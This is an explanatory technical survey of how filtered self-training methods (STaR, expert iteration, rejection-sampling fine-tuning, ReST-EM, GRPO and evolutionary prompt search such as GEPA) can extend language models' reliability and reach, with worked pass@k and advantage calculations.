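# How far filtered self-training can push language models beyond their original data distribution

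## What is filtered self-training, and what counts as going beyond the data?

A language model is a program that continues text. It is first trained on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and at that stage it produces more writing of the same kind. Filtered self-training is a family of methods for improving such a model with text it has generated. The model makes many attempts at a set of problems, a filter discards the bad ones, and the developers train the model on the rest or put the rest in its prompt. The main appeal is that it saves the cost of having people write thousands of solutions. But all the new text comes from the model, which raises the question of how the model could learn anything new from it.

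*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied an early version of the loop to addition. The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to add two whole numbers of equal length. The model wrote out its working digit by digit before giving the sum, following the format of a few worked examples in the prompt. In each round, the researchers gave the model 10,000 problems and kept the workings that ended in the correct sum. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on those workings and used it for the next round. At first, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%.

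The model improved fastest in the early rounds when it got a second try at each failed problem with the answer as a hint. With hints, one round raised its accuracy on two-digit addition to 32%. Without them, it stayed poor at sums of any given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. GPT-2, an older model, could not get the loop started, and Zelikman and colleagues concluded that a starting model must perform above chance to have anything to learn from.

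### Distribution, sampling, fine-tuning, filter

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of possible answers and their probabilities, and sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution. Of two answers sampled for the same prompt, one may be right and the other wrong. Initial training shapes the output distribution to resemble the training data, which is why people speak of a model's "original data distribution" and ask whether later training can go beyond it.

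A model's chance of solving a problem varies widely, even among problems that look alike to a programmer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short exercises given to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. A single sample had a 0.9 chance of passing the tests when the exercise was to add one to every number in a list. The chance was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions and 0.005 for undoing a simple letter-shuffling cipher.

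Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the parameters to make those texts more probable, which also makes similar texts more probable. As a result, a model can improve on problems it was not trained on. For example, when Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the later rounds, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had trained on none of that length.

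The filter decides which samples to keep, and when it checks correctness researchers usually call it a verifier. For addition, it compares the answer with the true sum, and for code it can run a set of automatic tests. Other loops use a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says a round can make progress only if some of the samples are good and different from one another, and the filter can tell the good ones from the bad. The second condition can fail even with a perfect answer key. On a five-option multiple-choice test, a blind guess matches the key a fifth of the time, and the filter then keeps any bad reasoning that came before the guess.

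### Why recognising can be easier than producing

In the addition loop, ordinary software checked the sums, so GPT-J did not have to recognize correct ones. Where no such software exists, the model may have to judge its own samples. This can work because models are often better at judging an answer than at giving one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a simple example: a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?" The first question requires only a choice between two tokens, while the second requires a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at every step. For many mathematical puzzles, finding a solution can also take far more computation than checking one, regardless of whether a language model is used.

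*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the idea as the generation-verification gap. A model grades its own samples, and its average score is recomputed with more weight on the samples it graded highly. The gap is this weighted average minus the ordinary average, and it measures how much the model could improve by using its own judgement. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) was right 8.8% of the time, and selection by its own grades added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models in the family gained essentially nothing. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking still takes some reasoning, which Song and colleagues suspect the small models lacked.

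On trivia questions the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, which seems to contradict the Paris example. Davidson and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They taught invented facts to eight models and found that each could verify a fact before it could state it, but in most cases the gap closed with further training. A gap in factual knowledge therefore shows up mainly for facts that a model has half learned. The tests also differed, since Song and colleagues had each model judge its own samples, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied candidate answers that the model had not generated.

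A model can even filter its samples without explicitly judging them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a majority vote, which treats the most common answer among many samples as correct. This helps whenever the most common answer is right more often than a single sample is.

### The methods

Four forms of the loop recur in the literature. Expert iteration uses search or repeated sampling to find better answers than the model gives unaided, then trains the model to imitate them. Self-taught reasoning (STaR) generalizes the addition loop by training the model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning ends in the right answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) draws several solutions to each problem, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions per question in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical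 Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Evolutionary prompt search mutates and combines prompts and selects among them by score, without changing the model's parameters.

Much of the evidence on how far filtered self-training can go comes from a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train reasoning models. RLVR also trains on the model's own samples and checks them automatically, but it updates the model continuously and learns from failures as well as successes.

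### Three meanings of "beyond"

Going "beyond the original distribution" can mean becoming more reliable, so that the trained model is right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example using hard graph-colouring puzzles. After RLVR, a small model solved 96% of them on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each.

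Going beyond the starting model can also mean solving problems outside that model's practical reach. A model's practical reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples.

Or the claim may be about novelty, meaning that the model produces a result absent from all human data, such as a proof that nobody had written down. Novelty is measured against the human record rather than the starting model, so it is independent of reach. If GPT-J learns to add four-digit numbers, that may extend its reach, but it contributes nothing new to arithmetic. A new proof, however, could already be within a starting model's reach if someone could find it by drawing enough samples and checking them.

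### Measuring reach with pass@k

Researchers usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, to distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from which problems it can solve at all. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

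Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose that a model makes 10 attempts at a problem, that 2 are correct, and that we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Of these, C(8, 3) = 56 use only the eight wrong attempts. The remaining 64 contain at least one correct attempt, and the estimate is 64/120, or about 0.53.

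This estimator is unbiased, or right on average over repeated experiments, because every group of three attempts is a fair trial of "three samples". A simpler method is to substitute the observed success rate of 0.2 for p in the formula, which gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. For k above 1, its estimates are too low on average.

The following figures, from Wu and colleagues, show how much the choice of k matters. They give the share of puzzles in a set called "dice" that each model solved at least once.

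| Samples per puzzle | Starting model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

A tester who stopped at four samples would have recorded zero for the starting model and might have concluded that training had created the skill. With 8,192 samples, both models succeed at least once, but the trained model succeeds on a far larger share of its samples.

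Pass@k has weaknesses too. It assumes that someone can pick out the correct sample, so it can be much higher than the accuracy a user without an answer key would get. A larger k also gives the model more chances to guess the right answer by luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky guesses by hand on a benchmark of school mathematics. They took the 25 questions that the starting model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Luck therefore does not explain much of the result on that benchmark, but it could explain more on tests with few possible answers.

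### Why zero successes does not mean zero probability

If a sample succeeds with probability p, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For the cipher exercise that Codex solved with probability 0.005, 100 samples have about a 61% chance of all failing. A run of n failures therefore gives only an upper limit on p, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A hundred straight failures are consistent with a success rate of nearly 3%, and Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures are still consistent with a rate of about 0.037%.

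No number of samples brings the limit to zero, and the true probability is hardly ever zero either. The function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value, so every finite answer has some chance of appearing. (Sampling software often cuts off the least likely tokens, which does rule out some answers, but users can change that setting.) Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the same point mathematically. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems with any non-zero chance of success, which provides almost no information about a model. This is why the definition of practical reach includes a "stated number of samples". A claim that a problem lies outside a model's reach is incomplete without that number, and it also depends on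 the prompt and the sampling settings.

### Where the disputes come from, and why they matter at release

Many arguments about self-training mix the three meanings. One side cites a steep rise in first-attempt accuracy as evidence of new abilities. The other draws thousands of samples from the starting model, finds the same answers there and concludes that training added nothing. On the "dice" puzzles, both sides would have their facts right. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a better score cannot by itself show whether training made the model's reachable behaviour more reliable or expanded the range of behaviour it can reach. Reliability and range can move in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls for results at values of k from 1 to 256.

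The addition experiment is ambiguous on this point because GPT-J's initial average accuracy of "less than 1%" is consistent with two different cases. If GPT-J began with a 0.5% chance on every two-digit sum, a thousand samples per sum would have solved 99% of them, and the loop made an existing ability reliable. If its chance on most sums was one in a million, a thousand samples per sum would have solved almost none of those, and the loop extended the model's reach.

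The difference matters to anyone judging a model at release. A developer tests the model before release, but people with access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service can run the self-training loop afterwards, which is one source of post-release capability drift. A tester with a good filter and a large sampling budget can, at least in principle, anticipate gains in reliability. Gains in reach are harder to foresee because the tester's samples contain no trace of them. If a model solves a problem in 0.03% of attempts, there is about a 9% chance that 8,192 samples will include no correct solution. Someone who later draws 100,000 samples can expect about 30 correct solutions and can train on them.

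## How do expert iteration, self-taught reasoning and rejection-sampling fine-tuning work?

The main algorithms for filtered self-training, published between 2017 and 2023, differ mainly in where they get answers better than the model's usual ones and in how they repeat the training.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration began with board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used it to learn Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The "apprentice" is a neural network that looks at a position and proposes a move immediately. The "expert" is a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of possible continuations and spends more of them on the moves that have done well so far. Each round has four steps:

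1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. The expert searches each position, using 10,000 simulated games.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict the results of the search.
4. The new apprentice guides the search towards promising moves, which produces a stronger expert for the next round.

In step 3 the apprentice network learns to predict the share of simulations that the expert's search spent on each move. If the search spends 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 3,000 on another, the network learns to give those moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Networks trained this way played better than networks trained only on the chosen move. Anthony and colleagues explain that this training penalises the network less for confusing two almost equally good moves.

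Step 4 lets the player keep improving. An apprentice trained on plain tree search roughly matched that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. But when a network of this kind guided the search, it beat plain search in 97% of games. Plain search with twice as many simulations, which takes about as much time as adding the network, won only 56%. The final player started with only the rules and won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament-winning program, with 10,000 search iterations per move on each side.

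DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. AlphaZero beat the conventional chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, which shows that a good apprentice can greatly reduce the amount of search needed.

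Language models rarely use tree search as the expert. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Each output goes through a compiler, and the model gets 8 rounds (16 in the last round of training) to repair it. Of 12,225 such attempts, 4,960 passed all the checks. The researchers rewrote some of the repaired outputs as if they were first attempts, so that the model would learn to produce them in one step. In other work, the expert is just repeated sampling with a checker, which makes expert iteration almost the same as the looped form of rejection sampling described below.

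### Self-taught reasoning

STaR replaces the search with a hint. The addition loop was one case of it, and the general algorithm runs as follows:

1. The prompt contains a few questions with worked reasoning. For each new question the model writes its reasoning and an answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, so it makes only one attempt.
2. The filter keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
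3. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The filter keeps this reasoning if it does end in the correct answer.
4. The researchers delete the hints, so that the training examples look as though the model had solved every question unaided. They then fine-tune the original model on both sets.
5. The new model generates the next round's reasoning, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

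One example in the hinted prompt is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning given is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before the checkout.

Without step 3, a question that the model always fails would never enter the training set. The hint lets the model sample reasoning given both the question and the answer, which may make it easy to write an argument that would be very improbable given the question alone. In principle, then, hints can add solutions that the model would practically never produce without them, although they require an answer key and the model still has to write the argument.

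The benefit of hints varied between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the hinted solutions covered just 0.5% of the training questions. The 72.5% on CommonsenseQA was Zelikman and colleagues' main result, and it nearly equalled the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

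### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses no hints and samples more solutions per question than self-taught reasoning. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions to the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K. They drew 100 solutions per question from this model and threw out any with a wrong answer or a calculation error. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on both these and the human-written solutions. They ran this process only once.

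With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, an average of 53 of the 100 solutions per question were correct, but they contained only about five distinct lists of equations. RFT raised the model's accuracy on the test questions from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 89 correct solutions per question but fewer than three distinct ones, and RFT did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of different solutions matters more than the number of correct ones. In support of this, training with all the duplicates included took much longer and gave similar accuracy.

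They reached 49.3% with LLaMA-7B by pooling solutions from several models, some of them larger, so the result is not pure self-training. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses the name RFT even more loosely, for a procedure in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the solutions. Gains from a stronger teacher's solutions are weak evidence of how far a model can improve on its own, so it is worth checking which model generated the samples behind an RFT result.

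### ReST-EM, or rejection sampling in a loop

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues repeated rejection sampling in a loop called ReST-EM. In each round they drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem, or 64 per programming exercise, and kept at most 10 correct ones for each. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's samples. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 6.34 percentage points, and it beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

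Repeating the loop helped a little. Singh and colleagues' model scored 41.0% on MATH after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. They also tested restarting each round from the original weights, which means one round can influence the next only through the text it generates. Restarting made little difference on the programming benchmark used for training, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different programming benchmark.

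The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads from a problem x to a correct answer. Let p(y | x) be the model's probability of writing solution y, and let r(y) be 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if not. The chance of solving the problem in one attempt is the sum of p(y | x) r(y) over all possible solutions, and the aim is to raise the logarithm of that chance. Nobody can add up every possible text, so the method works with a lower bound. For any distribution q over solutions,

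log Σ p(y | x) r(y) ≥ E_q[log r(y)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is an average over solutions drawn from q, and KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from p. Since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, a useful q must put all its weight on correct solutions.

The expectation step keeps the model fixed and chooses the q that maximises the bound. This q is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong solutions draws from exactly this distribution. The maximisation step then keeps q fixed and moves the model towards it, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining samples. Neither step can lower the bound, and after the expectation step the bound equals the average logarithm of the model's chance of solving each training problem. A round carried out exactly therefore cannot lower this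 average.

In practice, rounds only approximate the exact method. A problem with no correct sample drops out of the training set, even if more attempts would have solved it. The exact method also gives every problem the same total weight, whereas with raw counts a problem with 30 correct samples would count 30 times as much as a problem with one. The cap of 10 reduces this imbalance. Even an exact round guarantees nothing about problems outside the training set.

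Singh and colleagues also tried STaR's hints, but the hints produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had tried the alternative, sampling at a higher "temperature" (a setting that makes improbable tokens more common), and rejected it for the same reason, because the model picked up bad reasoning from lucky answers. The strength of the models may explain the difference, since a weak model's rare successes are more likely to be accidents. In both cases, the filter checked only the final answer of a mathematical solution.

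| | Expert iteration | STaR | RFT | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | Tree search | One attempt, then a hint | 100 plain samples | 32 or 64 plain samples |
| Weights at the start of training | New random weights each round | Original model each round | Pretrained model | Original model each round |
| Kept per problem | One search result per position | At most one solution | One per distinct list of equations, often about five | At most 10 solutions |
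| Does the loop repeat? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### How reinforcement learning differs

RFT draws all its samples from a fixed model before training, and ReST-EM refreshes them only once per round. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead draws a small batch, updates the model, and draws the next batch from the updated model, often repeating this hundreds of times. It also uses the failed samples, which all the methods above discard.

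GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score, so that the model can learn from doing better or worse than expected. GRPO leaves out that network and compares each answer with the others in its group, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If G samples for one problem have scores r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of sample i is

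A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that sample more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the standard version adds a penalty for moving far from a reference model. In *DeepSeekMath*, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

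Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct sample has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the two correct samples and −3.46 for the six wrong ones, so they sum to zero.

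RFT keeps the two correct solutions, gives each a weight of 1, and discards the other six. This still makes wrong answers less likely, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the correct solutions now take a larger share. But it doesn't specifically target the six mistakes the model made, whereas GRPO directly lowers their probability. When the checker scores only the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so if a failed solution contains five good steps and one bad one, all six steps become less probable.

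The weights also depend on how hard the problem is for the model. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that if a fraction p of the group is correct, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces rare successes and punishes rare mistakes.

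If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. RFT also learns nothing from eight failures, but it trains on eight successes, so easy problems can dominate its training data. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) built an RFT set from 100 counting problems. About a third of the problems were hard for the model, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples. GRPO concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that GRPO's learning signal grows with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. This value is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

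With plain sampling or GRPO, a model can't learn directly from a problem until at least one of its samples succeeds, which can limit how far training extends its abilities. Practice on other problems may still raise its chance of solving that one. Search and hints are used largely to produce a first success sooner.

### How much the failures add

*DeepSeekMath* compared three methods on a small model: RFT, an "online" version of RFT that keeps drawing new samples from the current model, and GRPO. Online RFT began to outperform ordinary RFT late in training, when the current model had diverged from the one that generated the original samples. GRPO outperformed both. However, GRPO used graded scores from a reward model, while both forms of RFT used a simple check of the answer, so the comparison does not isolate the value of learning from failures.

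Later results disagree about how training only on successes compares with GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the two competitive, and attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding problems on which every sample was wrong. Chaudhry found GRPO 8 to 11 points ahead of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), but part of that gap comes from stale data, because the RFT samples were drawn only once, from the starting model.

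Failures can also be useful without reinforcement learning. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which uses the wrong solutions that STaR discards to train a verifier. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) pair correct and incorrect solutions to the same question and train the model to prefer the correct one. They also recover some solutions that reach the right answer but then continue to a wrong one, by cutting the text at the right answer and asking the model to finish there. This uses the answer key, as STaR's hints do, but the model wrote the reasoning before the cut without seeing the answer.

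### What researchers still use

All four forms are still used in some way, though often as stages before or after reinforcement learning. STaR now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, as in *EpiCaR* (2026). Zhong and colleagues run a similar loop with several samples per question, restarting from the base model each round and mixing in a small set of seed examples. The reasoning in those examples came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the loop was not wholly self-taught. Chaudhry's repeated version of RFT follows ReST-EM.

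RFT can come before, between or after stages of reinforcement learning. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to an agent already trained with RFT. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses RFT between two reinforcement learning stages. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes four solutions per question, and the developers train a clean pretrained model on the best of them. For a recommendation system, *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) uses RFT at the end to combine several specialised GRPO models into one. In the last two cases, RFT mostly passes on what models have already learned through reinforcement learning.

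Expert iteration is still used where a checker is strict or an attempt takes many steps. *OptProver* (2026) applies it to formal proofs, and *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) applies it to agents that run simulated scientific experiments. In the latter study, two rounds of training a 27-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts brought no clear improvement. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) keeps the loop without training the model. Its agent starts each round in a fresh session and learns from earlier rounds only through saved files and notes.

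## What can evolutionary prompt search change while the weights stay fixed?

Evolutionary prompt search applies the sample-and-filter loop to a model's instructions. A language model writes many versions of a prompt, a program scores each version on sample tasks, and the language model writes the next round based on the best versions. Because the weights stay fixed, the method also works on models that people can use only through a company's interface.

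### Populations of prompts

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short description of the task and has a model write variations on it. Each member of the population combines task prompts with a "mutation prompt", an instruction for rewriting them. The program picks two members at random, compares their scores on batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It also mutates the mutation prompts. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, PaLM 2-L reached 83.9% with the evolved one-word prompt "SOLUTION", compared with 60.5% with a hand-written prompt that told it to plan before solving.

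*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the model recombine prompts as well. The model receives two parent prompts, writes a child that mixes phrases from both, and then alters it. Prompts with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and after each round the search keeps only the top-scoring half of the old and new prompts. A second variant rewrites only the parts where two prompts differ, on the theory that the parts good prompts share are worth keeping. On seven language-understanding tasks, this variant raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 71.1% with hand-written instructions to 77.1%.

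### How GEPA works

In both of these systems a bad prompt produces a low score and no explanation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, use the text of the failed attempts as well. Their optimiser (the name is short for Genetic-Pareto) can handle a system with several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. Each iteration has four steps:

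1. The program picks a candidate from the pool, runs it on three training tasks, and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
2. The scoring code returns a number and, where it can, an explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that the search missed.
3. A language model reads the current prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a new version of one prompt.
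4. The program reruns the three tasks. If the score has risen, it tests the new candidate on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the best validation average.

In step 3, the model is instructed to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" as well as general strategies. In one question-answering system, the original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. According to the evolved prompt, the first search tends to cover only part of what the question is about, and the second should look for whatever is still missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region.

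The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how the program picks candidates in step 1. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on three validation tasks, and prompt B scores 0.6 on all three. B has the better average, so a greedy search would develop only B and lose whatever makes A good at the first task. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and samples each in proportion to the number of tasks it leads, so it would choose B twice as often as A. On four benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B, selecting prompts this way raised scores by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

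An optional merge step combines two candidates that share an ancestor and contain improvements to different prompts in the system. The merged candidate keeps the improved prompts from both. If both contain a changed version of the same prompt, it takes the one from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging raised the average gain on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 12.2 to 13.3 points but lowered it on Qwen3 8B from 9.6 to 7.2. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they used the wrong merge settings for Qwen3 8B.

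### Prompt search against weight training

The headline comparison sets GEPA against GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described in the previous section, and against MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that chooses instructions and worked examples together. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, and spent most of them on scoring candidates. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

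| Benchmark | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (obeying exact output rules) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
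| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's largest leads over GRPO are on HotpotQA and HoVer. On both, GEPA's feedback listed the documents the search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better information, not from changing prompts instead of weights. GRPO also trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole network, although training the whole network on a shorter version of HoVer left a similar gap.

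The training budget matters too. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026), which shares GEPA's lead author, ran reinforcement learning for longer on the same 8-billion-parameter model. When the task was to predict a program's output, an evolved prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4% after about 280,000 attempts. On a hard version of HoVer, the prompt raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, while reinforcement learning reached 19.7% with at most 77,000 attempts. The paper concludes that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match weight training.

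The two papers are compatible if prompt search raises scores quickly and then stops, while weight training keeps improving them. In *P^2O* (2026), GEPA's best score stopped rising after about eight iterations. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to converge. Prompt search is often the better choice when a few thousand attempts are available, but its score at that point is a poor guide to what weight training could achieve.

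### What a different prompt can get from the same weights

p_θ(y | φ, x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x after prompt φ. Training changes θ, while prompt search changes only φ. The search can find prompts that lead to better answers, but the model's distribution of answers to any given text is the same before and after the search.

Different prompts can produce very different scores. The prompt "SOLUTION" contains no information about arithmetic, so PaLM 2-L must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right with that prompt. Agrawal and colleagues also used their search to look for prompts that lowered the score without contradicting the task. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting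 instruction instead of an answer.

Some gains are just as superficial. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models with 250 competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, mainly because more of its answers were complete and in a form the scoring program could read. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 82.8% to 90.4% because more of its answers were correct. GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA. This is consistent with the 20-point gain in the table, because Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for the evidence, and much of what its evolved prompts taught was how to search. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the models ten paragraphs that included the evidence.

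A prompt can also supply information that the weights don't contain. Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write code for a recent AMD processor, and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the code kept busy. With up to ten rounds of revision, the model averaged 4.25%. Access to technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. During the GEPA search, compiler errors triggered a lookup of the relevant manual sections, and the optimiser wrote what it found into the prompt. With a single evolved prompt and no access to the manuals, the model then reached 26.85%. It still had to understand the instructions, but some of the facts in them came from the manuals rather than its weights.

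In the extreme, a prompt could contain the answer key, so fixed weights put no useful limit on a score unless someone also limits what the prompt may contain. Giummarra and colleagues use "headroom" to mean the difference between the current score and the best score any prompt could reach. They point out that finding a better prompt gives only a lower bound on headroom.

Prompts can also supply the first success that reinforcement learning needs. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model must find a path between two points in a network. The starting model scored close to zero, and with reinforcement learning alone its score stayed there for about 250 steps. When GEPA revised the prompts between training steps, successes appeared around step 50. The feedback showed where each path went wrong, and with the revised prompts the model solved a few puzzles, which gave the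 training something to reinforce. The prompts play a role similar to the hints in STaR, except that they apply to every puzzle. As with GPT-J's addition, correct answers may have been rare at the start rather than impossible.

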